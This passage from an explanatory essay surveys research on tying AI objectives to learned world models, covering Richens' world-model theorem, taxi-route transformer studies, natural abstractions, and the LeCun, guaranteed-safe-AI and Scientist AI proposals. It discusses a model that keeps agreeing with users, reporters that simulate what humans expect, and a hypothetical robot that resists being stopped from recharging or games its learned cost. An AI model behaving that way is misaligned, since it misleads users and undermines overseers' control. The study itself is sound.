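| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs for each condition. With correct descriptions, the model learned to use them in six runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three, as the original model did.

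In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method undid only part of the damage. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected its ratings.

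Neither experiment required knowledge that people lacked. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, and the researchers knew the slant of every article because they had requested it. In the vault example, the prompt would have to describe an evaluator who knows things that no person knows. That description might instead lead a model to answer as a very careful person watching the video would, which is what a human simulator does.

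## Whether learned models contain human concepts

A robot can match "the bedroom is clean" to its learned model only if something in the model corresponds to a clean bedroom. Designers can count on this if capable agents have world models, if different learners arrive at similar concepts, and if those concepts include the ones needed to express human values.

### Why general agents have world models

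*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves, even if nobody gave it a model. This limits what agents can do without learning a model. Some agents do choose actions without any explicit model of what will happen next, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for this approach in 1991. He held that the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply react to what it senses.

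The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probability of each change stays the same over time. The agent observes the full state. It is given a goal, which may be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as "go to the bedroom, vacuum, return to the dock", or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

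The proof works by inferring what the agent knows from its choices between two incompatible subgoals. Suppose one pass of the vacuum removes a stain 70% of the time. The robot must use its first action to bet on whether more than *k* of the next 50 passes will succeed. An ideal robot bets yes when *k* is 34 or less and no when it is 35 or more. Someone who saw only the bets could conclude that the vacuum works about 35 times in 50.

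If a change has true probability *p*, the estimate obtained in this way satisfies

|estimate − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the probability is *p* = 0.7 and goals have *n* = 50 steps, it can be estimated to within about 0.09 from a perfect agent's choices. It can be estimated to within about 0.06 from the choices of an agent that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one but can handle goals of 1,000 steps. The bound is weak for rare events. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 50, the error could be 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the robot need not have an accurate estimate of how often a rare event such as a motor fire occurs.

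Agents that care only about the result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned any of the probabilities. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

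For Hibbard's purposes, one gap in the theorem is that it assumes the agent sees everything, while the robot usually can't see the bedroom. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view. It also shows that agents less general than the original theorem required contain enough information to compute a model.

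The other gap is that the theorist supplies the list of states. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the probabilities of moving between those states, but not that the agent itself divides the world into "clean" and "dirty" or uses a model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The information might also be spread through the whole policy, leaving no single part that designers could attach a goal to.

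### Good predictions from a poor map

A system can predict very well without recovering the structure behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

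Their main experiment used Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes written as lists of turns. They trained one model only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and another on random walks. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

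Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. A true map would get a compression score of 1 on this test, and no model scored above 0.5. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

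Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replied in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They examined the activations of the same kinds of model and found that the random-walk model does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

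| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues and the others from Vafa and colleagues. The choice of test partly determines how much of a map a model seems to have. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe that located the taxi in 91% of examples for the shortest-route model, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify few of the intersections for the same model.

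Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's errors to overlap among the directions that represent thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model then makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. This happened mostly late in long rides when the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

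A designer who wanted the taxi at a particular intersection could therefore attach a goal to the random-walk model's map, but the model would occasionally be wrong about whether the taxi had arrived. The models trained on shortest routes contain much less of a map to attach a goal to. Similarly, a household robot trained only on recordings of efficient cleaning might have a worse model of the flat than one that had also wandered around it.

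### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting suns. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force falls to a quarter when the planet's distance from its sun doubles. The model's predicted forces did not follow this law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

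This test measures what a model infers from a little new data. Someone who understands gravity needs few examples to predict forces. In the general version, the researchers retrain a model many times on small invented datasets in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the world. They then check whether the model gives the same answer to inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs that don't. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to confuse different boards with the same legal next moves.

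According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravitational forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason was unclear. One plausible reason is that the task did not require them. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse, which Johannes Kepler described before anyone had a theory of gravity.

These results are compatible with the theorem on general agents, because the theorem requires competence at many different goals, and a taxi model that breaks down after a few detours lacks that competence. But the results show that a model may not have a concept its designers consider fundamental if it can predict its training data without that concept.

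### Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

Two learners with good models of the world could still divide it up differently, but Wentworth expects them not to. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts condense the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of John Wentworth's work by three other researchers, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the effects quickly disappear in the noise. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, so almost anything that had to deal with the cat would track them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes abstraction as mainly a fact about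 the structure of the world. It is a separate claim that selection or training makes the inside of a mind reflect that structure.

To make this precise, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent. Take two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).
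- Redundancy: either observation is enough to determine Λ, so we can still recover it if the other is missing.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and we don't know which. We flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The first batch helps a lot in predicting the second, because about 700 heads in one makes about 700 likely in the other. Once we know the coin's bias, however, the first batch no longer helps us predict the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition. We can also infer the bias almost with certainty from either batch alone, so it meets the redundancy condition.

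If *X*₁ and *X*₂ were single flips, the bias would not be a natural latent, because one head would only raise the probability of the 70% coin from 0.5 to 0.7. Wentworth and Lorell's other examples include the temperature of a gas, which we can estimate from any sizeable part of the gas.

### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but use different latent variables, each of which meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. This holds because Bob's latent must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share, and Alice's contains only that information.

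For example, Bob might use the complete list of the first 1,000 flips as his latent variable, without thinking about bias. This meets the mediation condition, because *X*₁ gives no further information once it is known. Alice can still work out the bias from Bob's list.

The same example shows why the guarantee holds only for natural latents. If Alice used a variable that the first batch did not determine, such as the coin's mint year, Bob's list would not determine it either. If a human concept is a natural latent and the AI meets the conditions, the AI's model must contain enough information to evaluate that concept. De Blanc's method, by contrast, searches for the best available map between two models even if no good one exists.

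Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε and Alice's fails redundancy by ε′, then the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most

ε + 2ε′

In the worked example, the coin could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Alice's variable is whether the first batch of 1,000 flips had more heads or more tails, and Bob's is the exact bias. Seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Mediation holds exactly, so Bob's variable determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits.

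The theorem does not specify where the information is in the AI's model or how to extract it. Wentworth and Lorell note that people and AI systems would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

The requirement that the person and the AI system make the same predictions is also demanding, since people mostly want AI systems that predict better than they do. In a forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a respondent accepted that the theorem is not robust to approximate agreement, but mentioned partial ways around this. A participant also pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

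### Objections to the hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions* distinguishes the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that the mathematics of redundant information describes those abstractions correctly. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns what one model must contain if another has a natural latent. It doesn't show that natural latents are common, or that a trained network will represent them in a convenient form. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument for this, which is that a system with limited internal capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that is enough for prediction.

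The review also notes that the hypothesis holds only if abstractions are roughly discrete. Suppose one system tracks the speed and temperature of a gear, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. The weights can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such sums. If minds used these sums freely, each mind could have sensible abstractions and still share none with the others.

Charlie Steiner, a critic cited in the review, suspects that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to help with alignment, or that AI systems may not learn enough of them. Another critic, Steve Byrnes, argues that the work does not address the most important obstacles to alignment.

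*Abstractions are not Natural* makes much the same case as an earlier post whose title states the objection: natural abstractions depend on the observer. The mouse example is open to this objection because a flea looking for somewhere to live has good reason to track the cat's hairs. Wentworth's supporters can reply that animals and machines of similar size, in similar surroundings, need to predict many of the same things. That is a reasonable defence of "cat" and "floor" as natural abstractions, but it makes the hypothesis depend on how similar the learners' tasks are.

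### Tests of convergence between networks

Researchers can also test directly whether networks develop similar internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that networks' representations converge as the networks grow and improve, even if some process images and others text. The shared representation would reflect the statistical structure of the world.

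A common measure is neighbour overlap. Researchers give two networks the same 1,000 photos, list the ten photos that each network represents as most similar to a given one, and count how many are on both lists. If six are on both, the overlap is 0.6. Two unrelated networks would have an overlap of about 0.01 by chance.

Two networks with a high overlap could still arrange categories differently. For example, they could agree on which bedrooms resemble each other and which kitchens do, while only one of them represents bedrooms as closer to kitchens than to hotel lobbies. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of representations.

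Several papers from 2026 disagree about how much of the arrangement converges:

- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" version in which only local neighbourhoods converge. Calibration, which corrects the scores for chance similarity, left the growth of neighbour overlap with model size intact but largely removed the growth in a measure of overall similarity.
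- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations across the whole set of data also converge after calibration. Agreement becomes much weaker as the test demands that exact distances match.
- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall similarity when researchers calibrate a maximum over layers, and concludes that global convergence "remains open".

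The maximum tends to be too high, as does the best of many estimates in model exploitation. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 24 layers each have 576, so the larger networks are more likely to have a close match by chance. A correction for this must not remove real similarity.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Some older results are evidence against strong forms of convergence. *Natural Abstractions* cites a 2023 experiment in which small networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

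Most of this research compares networks that process images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone had tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions, the kind Hibbard's agent needs. Networks that converge with each other may also not converge with people. For example, two networks could draw the same line between "clean" and "dirty" in a place their owners would reject.

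### From "tree" to "consent" and "welfare"

Many networks contain recognisable human concepts. *Natural Abstractions* mentions a concept of trees in networks that generate images, and human chess concepts in DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. More recent examples include the secret word that Cywiński's team recovered from a language model and the signals in Gemma that helped Prasad's team spot false claims. Beckmann and colleagues found a "compass" in the taxi model that represents the direction of the destination. When they changed its setting, the taxi changed course.

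In these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for and could check whether they had found it. To train a probe for consent, they would need examples that people had labelled correctly, including cases in which someone appeared to consent but did not.

The concept of a tree, Wentworth's example in *The Pointers Problem*, is a favourable case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Seeing one part of a tree helps predict the rest, and a system predicting a landscape would do worse without the concept.

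Consent leaves much less evidence. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether it may throw out some old letters, and she agrees while a camera records her face and a microphone records her voice. Even a perfect reasoner could be only 90% sure from either recording alone whether she understood which letters the robot meant. That is 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so Wentworth and Lorell's limit is 2 × 0.47, or 0.94 bits. A yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about whether the robot's model represents her consent.

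More observations might help. Her reaction when she finds the letters gone would be good evidence of what she thought she had agreed to. But the robot would get this evidence only after acting, and only if she noticed.

People write a great deal about consent, including arguments about cases where someone agreed under pressure or without the relevant facts. A network that predicts this text well probably has to represent how people use the word, so a large language model is more likely to contain a usable concept of consent than a robot is to form one from camera images. But the language model might still learn a concept of what people would call consent after reading a description, which is what a human simulator would report. That concept would be wrong whenever the description left out something important.

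Welfare raises a different problem, because an AI could represent everything relevant to its owner's welfare and still not have her concept of it. Suppose its model contains accurate measures of her health and mood. One plan would give her 0.9 for health and 0.5 for mood, and another 0.6 and 0.9. The second plan is better if health and mood count equally (0.75 to 0.70), but the first is better if health counts for 70% and mood for 30% (0.78 to 0.69).

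Health and mood might both be natural abstractions that every capable learner finds. The weights on them are more like those in the gear example, where any mixture of speed and temperature is equally good for describing the gear. The AI could not learn which weights to use by predicting the owner's health and mood more accurately. It would have to learn them from her, and she may never have had to choose between the two.

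## Research programmes that put the objective in a world model

Four research programmes propose to state human intentions in terms of a world model, as Hibbard did, but each writes them in a different place. Suppose the owner of the flat wants the robot to clean without hurting anyone:

| Programme | Where the world model comes from | How designers would state "don't hurt anyone" | What has to pick out "hurt" |
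|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI | Learning | A cost that rises when a predicted state includes a person in pain | The cost |
| Guaranteed safe AI | People, learning or both | A formal limit on the probability of injury | The specification |
| Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI | Learning from records of who said what | A question about how likely an action is to injure someone | The question, as the model interprets it |
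| Steve Byrnes's brain-like AI | Learning from scratch | A built-in signal that responds to signs of pain | The signal, and the concepts that become attached to it |

### Costs on predicted states

In his lecture slides, LeCun (2023) divides an objective-driven system into six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module scores these states by the "discomfort" they cause the system, and an actor searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable. The system can then calculate how a small change to a plan would change the plan's cost, and use this to improve the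 plan step by step.

Suppose the robot can vacuum now or wait an hour. A dirty floor carries a penalty of 1 and an annoyed owner a penalty of 2. The world model predicts that the noise of vacuuming now would annoy the owner, so the robot waits. The arithmetic is simple once something in the robot has identified an annoyed owner in the predicted state.

The cost combines an intrinsic cost, which designers write and keep fixed, with a trainable critic that learns to anticipate it. LeCun's position paper suggests that the intrinsic cost could be low when the system perceives joy in nearby people, and high when it is close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool. He argues that such systems will be controllable and steerable because the fixed costs determine what they try to achieve, whatever the world model learns. V-JEPA 2 tested this kind of planning by comparing predictions with a goal picture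 to plan robot movements, but it did not test the kind of intrinsic cost LeCun describes.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody knows how to write the intrinsic cost (*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023). Some of LeCun's suggestions could work against human control. If a low battery raises a robot's intrinsic cost, for example, the robot has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Curiosity gives it a similar reason to avoid depending on people for new experiences.

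LeCun generally answers such worries by saying that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, however, because a system could achieve almost any goal more easily if it controlled its situation. LeCun treats safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe, which designers can work on as they build and test the system. Byrnes replies that designing an AI's motives is too important to leave as a detail for later.

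LeCun's paper describes the costs meant to produce kindness in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how an engineer might implement them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby people are feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the total. Engineers would then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

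Byrnes describes an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin so that they continually thank it. The network might give this scene the best possible score. The AI might also find that films of happy people score well, make its own, and discover odd textures that raise the score further. Byrnes points out that both learned parts have to generalise: the network to scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic to plans unlike any the system has tried. The planner makes this harder by searching for whatever these parts overrate, as in model exploitation.

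A reader replied that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's state, not raw video. This weakens the film example, since a good model would represent a film as a film. But people would then have to label internal states that they can't read. The world model also keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. If a number in the state stops tracking pain and starts tracking something else, the module will still compute the cost as if it tracked pain. Making the cost immutable exposes the system to this small-scale ontological crisis.

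*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes's criticisms of LeCun's architecture by suggesting changes that might address them. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post suggested training separate networks to translate the model's states into text. He also suggested updating the high-level parts of the world model only between versions of the system, perhaps over five years or more, so that people and the cost module could keep up. Such a system would be easier to check but would lose much of the advantage of learning continuously.

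Investors have backed LeCun's approach. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The company promises technology that can navigate the real world better than products like ChatGPT. Achieving that depends mainly on the world model and would not settle what to put in the intrinsic cost.

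### Specifications and proofs

LeCun's planner minimises its cost as far as it can. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, instead want a system to meet a fixed standard, with evidence that it does. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect the world.
- A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
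- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or a limit on the probability that it fails.

For the cleaning robot, the specification might require the probability of injuring anyone in a year to stay below one in 100,000. If the verifier can establish that the robot meets this limit, people don't need to be able to read the network that controls it. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system could in principle satisfy completely. A system that has done so gains nothing by looking for stranger plans with higher scores.

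The paper ranks possible world models by how much safety they would provide if engineers succeeded in building them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A learned simulator that people can't read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking how much weight it gives to models from science |
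| 3 | Causal models, possibly produced with machine learning, that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The world models of the Dreamer agents and V-JEPA 2 belong at level 1. Engineers write models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write one accurately enough for a system that deals with people or the world economy. Those models would have to be learned, or language models could write them as programs for people to inspect. One system can combine several levels, for example a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

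To model people, the paper suggests listing the ways someone might behave without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the robot is safe whichever way the person behaves. This keeps the model readable, but a long list may rule out nearly everything useful the robot could do. For example, if the owner might step backwards into its path at any moment, the robot may have to stop whenever she is in the room.

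#### Where the words get their meaning

The paper ranks specifications too, from none at all to a complete account of what people want in every context. At an intermediate level, designers write the specification in logic but use neural networks to connect some human concepts to physical states. A robot's rule might be "never vacuum while someone in the room is asleep", with a network detecting whether anyone is asleep.

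The verifier could then prove that the robot never vacuums when this network's output is above 0.5. The proof would be valid even if the network had learned to recognise closed eyes rather than sleep, but the robot could then vacuum while someone slept with a blanket over her face. The grounding problem is now in the network, which is easier to test than a whole policy but no easier to define.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes for it may fail under optimisation. They suggest several partial remedies. Designers can use conditions that guarantee safety but are stricter than necessary, or specify the safety of the whole system even if they can't specify what each part should do. For example, a car can have a formal rule against collisions even if nobody can formally define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. AI systems could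 also generate cases where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can choose between them.

#### Whether an accurate enough model is possible

A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the robot meets its specification in the model for *n* steps. The probability that it does so in reality is then at least

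(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, and someone still has to establish ε, including for situations not covered by the model's training data.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself have to predict the world well, so an accurate enough model must be possible. This doesn't show that people could read such a model, as the example of the vault and its predictor illustrates. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer explicit models, though any guarantee still depends on those assumptions being true.

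### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, tried to put this approach into practice under Dalrymple's direction. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme planned for a secure facility that would contain powerful AI and use it to produce narrower applications, with mathematical guarantees for the settings in which people would use them. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning.

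It abandoned that award in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the latest AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the required capabilities to arrive without the programme's help. He had already thought that probably none of the applicants would be selected. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical tools so that future AI systems could use them.

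Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirms in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million has gone to these tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* team page lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor. The hope in the original thesis was to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

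In the new plan, people and AI systems write the models and specifications together. The tools should let people move between informal and formal descriptions, and should reveal hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people's trust will have to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She therefore treats the choice of acceptable risks as partly a social question that the people affected should help decide. While a system runs, monitors would check whether its observations still fit the model.

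Starting with cybersecurity avoids much of the grounding problem because people designed the computer and can define its states, as they can with chess. A rule that no message from an unlisted address may reach a water pump doesn't depend on a learned concept. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core that has a formal proof of correctness and withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the designers' model can leave out.

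The later applications on Ammann's list include medical devices, power grids and robots that work around people. Their specifications will again need terms such as "injury" and "acceptable risk". Results from cybersecurity could show that AI greatly reduces the work of producing proofs, but they would provide little evidence about whether a specification can identify an injury in a learned model.

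### Questions to a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, wants the learned model to have no goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true. People, or ordinary software that people can inspect, then decide what to do with the estimates.

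The first stage rewrites the training data. Suppose an advertisement claims that a floor cleaner is harmless. The rewritten data would record that the manufacturer made this claim, with the date and source, but not that the cleaner is harmless. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Bengio and colleagues call this process contextualization and give requirements for it, but no finished algorithm.

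The predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement *y* given some context *x*. A second component, the explainer, proposes hidden facts that could account for the data, and for every recorded claim it has to include the possibility that the claim is true. "The cleaner is harmless" therefore becomes a hidden variable, and its probability depends on how well it explains the advertisement, the hospital records and the rest of the data.

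When someone proposes an action, a guardrail asks the predictor about a specified harm. It compares the probability of harm if the system acts, *p*, with the probability if it abstains, *p*₀:

excess = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

If the excess is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. Suppose the risk of someone in the flat being poisoned today is 0.1%, and using the cleaner would raise it to 1%. The excess is about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would stop the robot from using the cleaner. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, also plans to use it to check the actions of other companies' AI agents, as SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported.

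#### The argument for safety

Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The predictor can forecast that a warning would make the owner throw the cleaner away, but its training does not favour that outcome. It treats its own published predictions as interventions, much as Ortega and colleagues recommend for a model's own actions. Publishing a prediction can make it true, as with a forecast that a shop will run out of bread. If several predictions would each be accurate if published, the surrounding software chooses between them by rules that people can audit.

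Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The harms in question would require it to underestimate risk very badly, or in a coordinated way over many questions. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*

Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they score on the training objective before any training. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

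These figures are illustrative, and the strength of the result depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors as such. Both arguments are plausible but informal. A critic could reply that networks trained on human text learn many coordinated patterns that would be extremely rare in a random network. Contextualization is meant to stop the network from adopting the goals expressed in that text, so much of the case for a small *C* depends on how well it works.

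#### What the question refers to

The main objection the paper discusses is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. When someone asks whether a cleaner is harmful, the predictor might output what people would say, like the human simulator in the vault example. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden fact usually explains more of the data than a separate account of each speaker. If the cleaner is poisonous, that fact can explain complaints, hospital records and laboratory results. The explainer also has to output its reasons in words, and training penalises reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

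Bengio and colleagues' reply is strongest for subjects with many independent measurements, such as poisons. When the question is whether the owner consented to having her letters thrown away, nearly all the data might be what people say. "She appeared to agree" could then explain the records as well as "she understood and agreed". Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will prevail in such domains, but they treat this as an assumption to be tested. They want the system to express uncertainty or abstain when there is too little evidence for what a statement means.

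They accept that they have not fully solved the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution, because a hidden planner would still need a long series of coordinated errors to cause serious harm. But the theorem measures danger by the ideal predictions that the data and prior beliefs support. If the word "harm" refers to the wrong hidden variable even in those predictions, the predictor can match them perfectly and still let harmful actions through. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, ordinary mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

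LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. By August, after a grant from the Gates Foundation, it had raised more than $35 million (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). The safety argument followed in July 2026. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which it described as essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

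### Innate signals and learned concepts

Byrnes's own research concerns AI that learns and forms motives roughly as the brain does. A version of Hibbard's problem arose in evolution. Genes cannot refer to a particular friend or profession, because a child learns those concepts after birth, yet people come to care about their friends and their work. In Byrnes's account, the brain has innate drives, which correspond to LeCun's intrinsic cost, and a learned world model. A learned critic connects the two by predicting which thoughts and plans will lead to innate rewards.

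A child who tastes cake gets an innate signal from the sugar. The concepts active at that moment, such as "cake", become associated with the signal, and the child later finds the thought of cake attractive. In a simple version of such learning, each concept *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the critic's prediction is the sum of the weights of the active concepts. After each experience, every active concept's weight changes by the same amount:

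*wᵢ* ← *wᵢ* + α · (signal − prediction)

Suppose a robot has a built-in signal that equals 1 when its owner smiles. She smiles whenever the bedroom is clean, the camera picture is tidy and she has just praised the robot. The robot learns a weight for each of these three things. If the weights start at zero and the three things always happen together, each weight ends up at one third. The robot's objective then includes all three, although its designers intended only the clean bedroom.

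Further experience can separate the concepts, but only if the signal responds to the difference. If a picture that makes a dirty room look tidy fools the owner, she smiles, and the robot learns to value the picture more. Solving the grounding problem therefore depends on the innate signal, which must be simple enough to write before the model exists but must still occur in the right cases.

Sugar is easy in this respect because the tongue detects it directly, whereas no sensor detects another person's happiness. Most people still care about it, so Byrnes concludes that some mechanism for kindness must exist and that designers could in principle build one. He guesses that the brain's innate drives would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, and that only some of those lines matter for AI, but nobody knows what they are. He does not claim that a brain-like system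 without those lines would be safe, and compares it to a person with hunger, pain and curiosity but no concern for others, who may cooperate only while it is useful.

One reader suggested taking human values from a language model instead, since GPT-4 could already reason about right and wrong. Byrnes answered that he knew of no way to turn human text or films into a plausible version of the brain's innate drives. He added that GPT-4 differs from the system LeCun proposes.

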